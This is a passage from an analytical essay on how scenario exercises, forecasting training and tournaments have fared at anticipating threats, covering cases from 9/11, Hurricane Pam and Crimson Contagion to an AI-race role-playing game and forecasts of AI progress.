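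| 1999 | Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A suicide hijacking by al-Qaeda | They judged it unlikely |
| Before the attacks | Military air defence planners | A hijacked airliner from overseas hits the Pentagon | They dropped the idea from an exercise as too unrealistic |

Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that he knew of the danger more from Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. This is some of the better evidence that fiction can warn of threats, since a senior official took the idea seriously before the attacks. But Clarke did not, or could not, get the government to strengthen its defences against hijackers.

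Investigators compiled these cases after the attacks, so hindsight may have influenced which ones they chose. Clarke said a warning about suicide hijackings would have been hard to spot among tens of thousands of threat reports, "probably hundreds of thousands". If ten reports out of 50,000 were about aircraft as weapons, an analyst reading 100 a day would have seen one every 50 days on average. The idea was also far from universal. In 1996 a presidential commission on aviation security consulted experts inside and outside government, but its report never mentioned suicide hijackings.

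The FAA's analysts named the threat and also judged how likely it was. They assumed that al-Qaeda would hijack a plane to bargain for prisoners, above all the cleric Omar Abdel Rahman. Because a suicide attack would rule out bargaining, they called it "an option of last resort". A numerical forecast based on the same assumption would have been just as misguided, but someone could have revised a number, say 2% within three years, when new evidence arrived.

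Clarke's exercise exposed a more practical gap, the lack of any mechanism for asking the President for rules of engagement. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, but they would need those rules first. Air defence planners practised against hijacked aircraft, but only ones coming from abroad, which would have given them time to identify the target and launch fighters. That time made the threat look manageable, but the hijackers of 2001 took over domestic flights.

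### Making imagination routine

The Commission recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". Since Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies had developed methods for avoiding surprise attacks, mainly by the Soviet Union. The methods had four steps in common:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
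3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
4. Set up defences, or at least arrange an earlier warning.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not take these steps for attacks with aircraft. If it had looked at the problem from the terrorists' side, the Commission argued, it would soon have noticed that they needed a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet, and flight training would have been an obvious sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on warnings because nobody had set up the warning system to look for such signs.

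This procedure closely resembles threatcasting, with its flags and gates. Only the first step depends on imagination, and several people had already completed it. The later steps need staff, money and someone with the authority to insist on them.

The Commission already knew about the flight schools when it described what a red team would have found, and it acknowledged the danger of hindsight. Clarke conceded that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had adopted it immediately. He also underestimated the scale. A week before the attacks, he asked the national security adviser to imagine the day after a strike that had killed "hundreds" of Americans, but nearly 3,000 people died.

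Exercises can lead to action when they demonstrate a weakness instead of only describing it. *Imaginer au-delà de l'imaginaire* (Fayet and Férey, 2023) gives the example of Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which hackers from America's National Security Agency penetrated the Defense Department's entire network in four days. The following year, a presidential directive included cyber risks among the country's potential threats. The threat wasn't a new idea, as the 1983 film *WarGames* had already shown a boy hacking into a military computer. But officials could dismiss a film as fantasy, or a paper exercise like Clarke's as speculation, more easily than they could dismiss a successful intrusion into their own network.

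### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004 more than 300 officials and planners met to plan a response to Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that floods New Orleans. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Katrina, describes what the exercise got right. In both storms, water covered much of the city, state and local agencies could not cope, and hospitals struggled to evacuate patients.

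However, the planners predicted 67,000 deaths, about 45 times the toll of more than 1,500 given in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). An earlier planning document from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had suggested a possible 5,000 deaths in the city, which was much closer. Two days before Katrina arrived, FEMA officials still expected it to be worse than Pam. One likely reason for the error is that most residents left before the storm. The organisers had cut evacuation before landfall and five other topics from the exercise when FEMA found the proposal too expensive, although witnesses said that other plans already covered evacuation.

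Officials used parts of the plan in 2005. Rescue crews took thousands of people to dry ground, as the planners had proposed. Some went on to medical staging areas, also planned in the exercise, but crews left many others on patches of dry land with no food, water or transport.

The planners had foreseen the transport problem too. In July 2005 they called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be ready 50 hours before a storm hit, but no level of government arranged them. Participants reported at the time that transport planning was less than 10% done.

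Funding problems explain some of the delay. Louisiana first asked FEMA in August 2000 to fund the plan. After the 2004 workshops, FEMA postponed a follow-up session because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel, though it eventually committed more than $1.5 million to the project. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports Senate committee chair Susan Collins's complaint that the delays left officials without further planning documents when they needed them. State and local officials replied that ideas from Pam had reduced the harm.

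Both sides could be right. The exercise probably saved some lives, and an earlier one might have saved more. But Pam provides very little evidence about whether scenarios reveal new threats, because planners had worried about this disaster for years, especially after Hurricane Georges narrowly missed the city in 1998. *Senate Hearing 109-403*, the record of a U.S. Senate hearing on Pam, includes a description of a hurricane as a "predicted, known, and trackable event".

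### Crimson Contagion

The second famous rehearsal took place from 13 to 16 August 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared. The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes an imaginary influenza virus that infects tourists in China, spreads around the world on their flights home and reaches the United States in Chicago. Officials from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part. The scenario forecast 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

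More than a million Americans had died of COVID-19 by November 2022, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022). The exercise's estimate was about half the actual toll, much closer than Pam's. Some of that accuracy was luck, since the organisers were describing a different virus.

Several of the exercise's findings about government came true within months:

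- **Leadership.** Participants found that HHS had the job of leading the response but no good way to direct other departments. In March 2020 FEMA took over as lead agency.
- **Money.** HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately. In January 2020 its two emergency funds were nearly empty, and the administration waited until late February to ask Congress for more.
- **Supplies.** The exercise showed that the country couldn't make enough masks, and that other countries would compete for them. By late March 2020 some health workers were wearing garbage bags for protection.

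The exercise also skipped the first weeks of the outbreak, beginning 47 days after the first American case. In the real pandemic, that point was 8 March 2020. By then the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent out faulty test kits, and it had tested fewer than 1,200 people by the end of February. An exercise that began on day one might have forced participants to ask how they would find cases without a working test.

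The organisers also chose influenza, as most earlier pandemic planners had. The Senate committee concluded that this focus left the government poorly prepared for other new pathogens. In late January 2020, Chinese scientists were already warning that about half of COVID-19 cases spread without symptoms, which made the disease much harder to contain.

Officials did little about many of the lessons, according to a New York Times report relayed by HuffPost. But they had little time, because the after-action report is dated January 2020, when the virus was already spreading, and nobody could have built a mask industry in a few weeks. A better criticism is that the government had known for years how few masks its stockpile held. The exercise may still have done some good that is hard to measure, because Government Technology reported that Connecticut health officials who took part later helped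 lead their state's response.

After COVID-19, the federal government also responded poorly to the 2022 mpox outbreak, according to CIDRAP's *GAO report*, a news article on a government audit. The auditors found that HHS still had no department-wide programme for identifying and fixing recurring problems.

Pandemics, like hurricanes, had known precedents. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so a forecaster in 2019 could have started from a base rate of about 4% a year without holding an exercise. The exercise revealed that HHS and FEMA used incompatible information systems, which the forecaster would not have learned from the base rate.

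The organisers of Pam and Crimson Contagion chose each threat in advance, and the participants discovered how the government would fail to deal with it. People also remember these exercises because disasters followed so quickly. Governments hold many exercises about disasters that don't happen, and journalists have little reason to look them up.

### How well officials judge uncertainty

An official who leaves an exercise with a vivid threat in mind still has to judge how likely it is. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman tested this skill in 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials made 63,130 judgments in surveys at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. In a typical question, they estimated the chance that NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

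The officials were severely overconfident. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman's Brier scores count only one of the two possible outcomes, so doubling them puts them on the scale from 0 to 2. On that scale the average official scored 0.56, and 68% of officials did worse than the 0.50 they would have got by always answering 50%. The officials could usually tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

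Friedman also found that officials tended towards false positives, too readily believing false statements. He asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%, so the average estimate was about five percentage points too high. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false.

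If that explanation is right, scenario exercises could make the error worse, because an exercise presents one threat in detail and asks participants to imagine it happening. Organisers could counter this by presenting several rival explanations or outcomes, which Friedman recommends for intelligence analysis in general.

Overconfidence can also produce the seemingly opposite mistake of dismissing a real threat, as officials did before 2001. The surveyed officials were too sure both that likely statements were true and that unlikely ones were false. The 32% shouldn't be applied directly to warnings of new attacks, because survey statements are true far more often than such warnings are.

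Most of the questions were about present facts, and only 2,546 of the judgments were forecasts. Overconfidence was even greater in the forecasts, though those questions may have been harder. Friedman also measured quick intuitions rather than finished analysis, so professional analysts working carefully may do better. He cites a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts that were, if anything, too cautious.

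A little training helped. Friedman gave a random group of officials a text about the overconfidence of earlier participants, which took two minutes to read on average. On the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, they scored about 0.55, compared with 0.58 for those who didn't see it. They still did worse than someone answering 50% every time, but few other additions to an exercise would take so little time.

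### Playing out the race to advanced AI

Exercises about advanced AI are a harder test than exercises about hurricanes, because no past event shows what should happen. One of the best documented is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that grew out of sessions at Oxford and Cambridge from 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

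A game lasts between four and five hours on average, usually with 8 to 12 players. It runs as follows:

1. The players split into four teams. Two represent governments, such as the United States and China, and two represent technology companies.
2. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions in its own words and decides how to allocate its AI research. It can keep either choice secret.
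3. The facilitator works out the results of all the teams' choices at once and tells the players what has happened.
4. Research moves a team up two ladders of AI capability, one for understanding language and the world and one for learning to act in complex environments. New applications bring predefined harms that players can try to reduce.
5. At the top is "radically transformative AI". Each team has its own conditions for victory, and under some conditions everyone loses.

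Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 12 recurring patterns in the games. Players stole one another's AI models and research secrets in most games. Companies emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. American companies sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. The side losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always depended on cooperation, but cooperation was difficult and cheating was common.

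These patterns are useful as a list of things that could go wrong. Some of them, like the findings of Crimson Contagion and of RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, concern how institutions might behave under pressure. Participants in Two Moonshots realised that the government needed some way to check a company's claim to have built AGI.

How often the patterns occurred is less certain. The facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and relied on memory and some reports to clients for the rest. For the study, each of the three listed their answers independently, and they then grouped the answers under the guidance of a colleague who hadn't run any of the games. This was better than an informal discussion, but they had shared their experiences for years, so their answers may already have influenced one another.

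### How much the rules decide

The three facilitators also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". The game's rules could plausibly have produced some of the patterns.

For example, the teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. The game treats teams that finish in the same turn as tied, even if months would have separated them in reality. Players also tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data, as one would expect when progress in the game depends on resources. Transformative AI is at the top of the game's ladder, so the teams' reaching it is not evidence of whether or when real developers will.

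Other results depend on the facilitator's judgment. Facilitators differed in how they decided whether a company's advanced AI was safe, which is probably the most important question in the game. None of the 12 patterns involves an AI system acting against its developers' wishes. If that happened in some games, it was because a facilitator decided it did, so its frequency would mostly reflect what the three facilitators believed about AI safety.

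The players' backgrounds also affect the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China was "generally more consistent and rational" than the United States in reducing risk. But 21 of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight were entirely online. The result mainly shows how people interested in AI risk, most of them probably Western, imagine the Chinese government. Even American players had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president.

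The 43 games therefore provide much less evidence than their number suggests. If one facilitator thinks that stealing an AI model is easy and lets most attempts succeed, all of that facilitator's games, perhaps 20 of them, will include successful thefts. On a question like how often theft succeeds, the study has closer to three independent observations than 43.

The facilitators also say that running the game greatly increased their concern about a race, and particularly about a war over AI. They may have learned something real about how rivals behave. But they had also repeatedly watched wars break out in a game they had designed, and people tend to overestimate the chance of things that come easily to mind. If they had written down a probability of war before the first game and after the last, others could have seen how far their views moved and later scored both forecasts.

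They had practised with rapid change, but they admit they were still instinctively unprepared for the speed of progress when it appeared in a real product. They adjusted their plans afterwards.

These problems would matter less if the game were used only for teaching, its main purpose. But its designers also use it to explore plausible futures and offer the results to policymakers. Exercises can also influence written forecasts, as with the scenario AI 2027, which drew partly on wargames.

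Designers can find out how much their rules matter by changing them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention an existing type of policy game that compares players' decisions under different conditions. Facilitators who had no part in designing Intelligence Rising could run 20 games with turns of the current length and 20 with turns a quarter as long. If teams tied in 15 of the first 20 games but only four of the second, the ties would mostly come from the rules. If they tied about as often in both, the pattern would deserve more attention, although it would still show only how people behave in a game.

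## Controlled tests of scenario thinking against probability training

Controlled experiments, which change one feature of an exercise and keep the rest the same, are also the best way to find out whether imagining futures makes people better at predicting them. Psychologists have run such experiments with forecasters, intelligence analysts and engineers. The closest to a direct comparison of scenario training and probability training took place in the forecasting tournament that IARPA began in 2011.

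### The first year of the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, the university team that won the tournament, recruited 2,246 people for its first year. Of these, 1,593 stated probabilities directly and the rest traded in prediction markets. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 1,593 to receive no training, scenario training or probability training. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, work alone but see how others had answered, or work in teams of up to 25. This made nine groups of about 177 people each.

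The courses took about 45 minutes. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a scenario course that taught forecasters to think through the best and worst cases, question their assumptions and identify the main causes at work. It resembled the training that intelligence agencies already gave their analysts. The probability course taught forecasters to look for comparable past events, start from base rates, average estimates from polls, models and experts, and watch for biases such as overconfidence.

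One question in September 2011 asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. Someone who had taken the scenario course might have imagined two navies clashing, or a patrol boarding a fishing boat, and asked what would have to happen first. Someone who had taken the probability course would have asked how often such deaths had occurred, which was in about 20% of four-month periods.

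The courses overlapped, because the scenario course also taught people to use decision trees, to avoid predicting too much change, and to make the probabilities of rival outcomes add up to 100%. The trial therefore compared two ways of arriving at a probability. It didn't test exercises like the French Red Team's, in which nobody states a probability.

Both courses worked. People with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still. The p-value for the gap between the two courses was .026, which means that if they had been equally good, luck would have produced a gap this large about one time in 38. Mellers and colleagues also published average Brier scores (lower is better) for forecasts made at different points in a question's life:

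| Way of working | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' answers | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' answers | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' answers | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
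| In a team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In a team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Averaged over the three ways of working, scenario training improved first-week scores by 0.04 but later scores by less than 0.01. Probability training improved scores by nearly 0.06 in the first week and by 0.04 after that. Thinking in scenarios seems to have helped mostly while a question was new. Perhaps people are most likely to fix on one outcome too soon then, though the trial didn't test this. By the last week, working in a team helped more than either kind of training did.

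A later analysis by the same research group makes the ranking of the courses less certain. Chang and colleagues looked only at people who had answered more than 30 questions. In this group, both courses lowered the average Brier score from 0.42 to 0.38, with no real difference between them. But the analysis included only 232 people with training, compared with about 1,055 in the original. If the original gap was real, a sample that small would detect it only about one time in five. Leaving out less active forecasters can also bias the randomized comparison, because people with training tended to answer fewer questions.

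Both courses seem to have helped a little, and probability training may have helped slightly more. The gains were small in absolute terms. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 54% chance scores 0.42, and one who gave it 56% scores 0.38.

Nobody repeated the direct comparison, because the organisers merged the two courses in the second year. People who took the combined course scored 12% better than people without training, and later versions improved scores by 6% and 7%. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which of the course's principles they had used. Their forecasts averaged 0.17 when they cited comparable past events and 0.40 when they cited "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" (lower is better). This is weak evidence against thinking about surprises, since people probably cited comparable events on questions where good comparisons existed, and those questions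 may have been easier.

The trial can't show which kind of thinking is better at finding new threats, because the organisers supplied every question, and the questions stayed open for only about three months on average.

Trained forecasters were surprised even by a threat that the organisers had named. On 11 December 2011 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The project's best forecasters had started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, equivalent to a steady forecast of 15%. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, scoring 1.31, equivalent to 19%. This one result doesn't show that the training was harmful, because events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

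### Why a detailed story seems likely

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14%, and the second group's averaged 0.47%.

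This is the conjunction fallacy, because the break alone must be at least as likely as both events together. Suppose the chance of an invasion is 2%, and the chance of a break after an invasion is 20%. The chance of both is 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4%. If there is a 0.1% chance of a break without an invasion, the total chance of a break is about 0.5%.

Tversky and Kahneman think people more naturally judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, a probability of 20% in this example. That higher number then raises their estimate for the whole story, even if they know they should also allow for how likely the cause is. They found the same pattern when they asked students about floods. The students judged an earthquake in California that caused a flood and drowned more than 1,000 people to be more likely (3.1%) than a flood anywhere in North America that drowned as many (2.2%).

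As with the West Point story about a dirty bomb, every added step makes the plot less likely, even when each step seems easy. If criminals need to complete five steps to shut down a hospital, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the plan has a 33% chance of success (0.8⁵).

Stories also draw attention away from failures that could happen in many different ways. If the same hospital has 20 independent systems, each with a 3% chance of a serious breakdown this year, the chance that at least one will break down is 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰). That is more likely than the criminals' success, but it is harder to turn into a story because nobody can say which system will fail.

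The Istanbul experiment doesn't show which estimate was further from the truth, because different people judged the two versions, though people often use it to discredit scenarios. Perhaps those who read only about a break in relations hadn't thought of Poland, and their estimate of 0.14% was too low. If so, the story reminded the others of a real danger, even if it also confused their arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

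People make this kind of mistake much less often when a question asks about numbers of cases, such as how many men out of 100, instead of probabilities. This wording is harder to use for an event that can happen only once.

### Splitting the future into scenarios

People can also give an event a higher total probability when they judge several stories about it one after another, which psychologists call an unpacking effect. Someone might give a 10% chance to a serious cyberattack on a hospital this year, then read five stories about different attackers and give each of them 5%. If at most one of the stories can come true, the total is now 25%, although nothing has happened to make an attack more likely.

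Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, cite two experiments from 2005 in which students estimated either the chance of a terrorist attack or the separate chances of an attack by al-Qaeda and an attack by anyone else. The separate estimates added up to 2.4 times the single estimate, even though together they described the same event.

Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports on expert forecasts that he collected over almost 20 years. According to Collins, the experts barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ideas and distrust grand theories. The foxes clearly forecast better. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount the evidence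 required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

Tetlock asked specialists to judge the probability of broad outcomes, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and then to split these into more detailed scenarios and judge each one. Their probabilities then added up to more than 100%, and the foxes' totals rose further than the hedgehogs'. Foxes tend to find some merit in each story, including those a hedgehog can dismiss for contradicting the big idea. The open-mindedness that usually made foxes more accurate therefore left them more prone to this error.

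This matters for organisations that choose open-minded people for scenario exercises, as most would. Tetlock's result suggests that participants should check what their probabilities add up to before anyone uses them. If the stories cover every possible outcome without overlapping and the total is 160%, at least some of the probabilities must be too high. The result doesn't mean that organisations should choose hedgehogs instead, since hedgehogs may not think of the threat at all.

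### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a method for weighing competing explanations, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. An analyst lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 to 2. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it.

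Ignoring the positive ratings can give strange results. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it, for a total of −2. A rival explanation with almost no support and only weak evidence against it totals −1, so the method ranks the rival higher.

An American government handbook calls the method "highly effective" without citing any evidence. Mandel and colleagues tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just learned the method and had to use it, while the others could work as they liked. Each analyst read about a prisoner from an invented region whose four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They were given 12 facts about him, such as his age group and languages, and told how common each trait was in each tribe. They then estimated the chance that he belonged to each tribe. A standard calculation gives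 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

Analysts who used the method were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for those who didn't. The difference could easily have been luck, but there was no sign that the method improved accuracy. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33 points. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% in the group using the method and 154% in the other group. The method did help analysts judge which facts were most informative, but this didn't make their final estimates more accurate.

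Simple arithmetic helped much more. If an analyst's four answers are 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they add up to 120%, and subtracting five points from each brings the total to 100%. Corrections like this reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of different analysts lowered it to about nine points, a total reduction of 61%. Mandel and colleagues made the corrections after the analysts had finished, so the analysts didn't have to learn anything new.

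However, the arithmetic works only if the list of possibilities is complete. The prisoner had to belong to one of the four tribes, but an analyst looking for new threats can't know that the list covers everything. If the analyst lists four ways an enemy might attack and gives them probabilities that add up to 100%, none is left for a fifth. Adding "something else" as an option fixes the arithmetic, but the analyst still has to work out what that might be. The experiment didn't test whether Analysis of Competing Hypotheses helps with that.

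### Imagining that a plan has failed

The best experimental evidence for scenario thinking comes from research on how people generate reasons. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events. Some imagined that an event had definitely happened, while others considered an event that only might happen. Those who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons.

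The psychologist Gary Klein used this result to promote the premortem, a short exercise for testing plans. The leader announces that the project has failed badly, and everyone writes down why. They take turns reading out their reasons, then improve the plan. Klein wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Harvard Business Review, 2007) that imagining an event has happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

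Collins points out in *The premortem* that the word "correctly" is wrong, because the 1989 study counted reasons without judging their quality. Someone who would normally list 10 reasons would list 13, and all three extra reasons could be nonsense. A longer list may still include more of the real reasons, but the study did not measure what share of the listed reasons were correct.

A later experiment came much closer to testing whether people can find an unexpected danger. Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, compared premortems with ordinary brainstorming. Collins describes the published version, in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. They had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse, which sets off an explosive near its target, to a torpedo that had detonated on contact.

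The plan came from a real project, so there was a record of the serious risks its original managers had missed. A panel of senior academics checked which teams had found them, and scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique each team had used. Premortem teams found more of the missed risks and listed more risks that scored well on both measures.

This is some of the most relevant evidence for scenario exercises, because the teams had to name the dangers themselves and their answers could be checked against an answer key. But the experiment used a single historical case and only about 20 teams. Its plausibility scores are opinions, so they can't show how many of the other risks would have been false alarms. The experiment compared two ways of generating ideas, and nobody stated probabilities, so it doesn't show that premortems would beat a group of forecasters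 who wrote their own questions.

Other studies have measured how premortems affect confidence and the quality of plans. Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for locking down a university during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Premortems reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. This recovery is an improvement only if the solutions were good. In *Premortem light*, teams made better plans and fewer errors with a short premortem than with their usual way of checking plans, and they took no longer overall.

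In three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, Gandhi (2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining a success. But premortems also made people more likely to blame possible failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and didn't make them more likely to do anything to improve their results.

The largest collection of real cases comes from EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy. It reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, and concluded that they had greatly helped project teams identify risks. The reviewers were users who already liked the technique, so their conclusion deserves less weight than the torpedo experiment.

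Premortems may work partly by getting people to say what they already know. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns. A member who had said nothing until the premortem warned that the software would run badly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a solution but had been reluctant to mention it. Bringing out hidden worries is useful to a project manager, but it is a different skill from imagining a danger that nobody in the room has considered.

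### Which methods predicted technology best

Experiments usually last an hour or a few months, so the evidence about longer periods comes from old forecasts. In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, completed a large comparison of forecasts with actual outcomes for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy, the team extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents. Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and the team could check 1,055.

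Only two of the nine features it examined, the method and how far ahead the forecast looked, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Numerical trends were better for predicting when something would happen, but experts were better at judging whether it would, and methods that collected their views produced the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened.

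That division is useful for anticipating threats, because a warning can identify a real danger but get the date wrong, as Shell's did in 1972. It would make sense to ask experts which dangers are feasible, then use any available trends to estimate how soon those dangers might arrive.

The comparison was not an experiment, because forecasters chose their own methods. They probably used trends mostly for technologies that were already improving steadily, such as computers, which would make trends look more reliable than they are for novel threats. The team also had to leave out anything too vague to check. That would exclude most of the stories in a typical scenario exercise, so the study is much better evidence about forecasts than about scenarios.

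### Asking language models for stories

Researchers have also tried using fiction to get better predictions from AI. In 2024 the economists Van Pham and Scott Cunningham tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on events from 2022. The models' training data at the time ended in September 2021. Pham and Cunningham asked some questions directly. For others, they asked the models to write a story set in the future, such as a scene in which a family watches the Academy Awards and hears the winners announced.

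GPT-4 predicted the winners of major awards much more accurately in the stories. It also predicted economic trends better when it wrote as Jerome Powell, then the chair of the Federal Reserve. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained the model to be cautious about making predictions, and fiction bypassed that caution. If so, the stories revealed forecasts the model could already make but didn't improve its judgment. The test also covered only a few kinds of event, and awards have a short list of nominees, so the model didn't have to think of the possible winners itself.

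Newer work has not supported the idea that stories make models better forecasters in general. In 2025 Janna Lu gave more recent models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that they did worse when she asked for a fictional narrative than when she asked for a probability directly. That year Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, tested 38 prompts on several models and found that most made hardly any difference. Prompts that mentioned base rates helped slightly, much as the probability course had helped people in 2011, but telling models to use Bayesian reasoning made them less accurate.

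The models in both studies are now well behind the best available. Both studies also scored answers to questions that people had already written, so they did not test whether asking a model for stories would identify threats that nobody had thought to ask about.

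## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress and AI risk

Several groups have asked forecasters for probabilities about AI, and enough of their questions have resolved to show a pattern. The best-known attempt to cover unprecedented dangers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were split roughly equally between superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

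### Four months of argument

Nobody can wait until 2100 to score a forecast of human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary tournaments suit such risks badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that reveal much about the long run. So the organisers also offered bonuses for explanations that persuaded others and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. The tournament had four stages:

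1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read a summary of another team's reasoning before making its final forecasts.

In the end, the median expert estimated a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster's estimates were 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The groups disagreed most about AI, and hardly anyone changed their mind.

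Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions whose answers would not be known soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

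The experts were an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The 6% and 20% therefore come from people willing to spend months debating threats to humanity, and other specialists might have given quite different numbers.

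### What had happened by 2025

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had put on the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
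| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question gives these Brier scores, where 2 is the worst possible:

- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² + (0.977 − 0)² = 1.91
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² + (0.914 − 0)² = 1.67

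Someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 50% would have scored 0.5.

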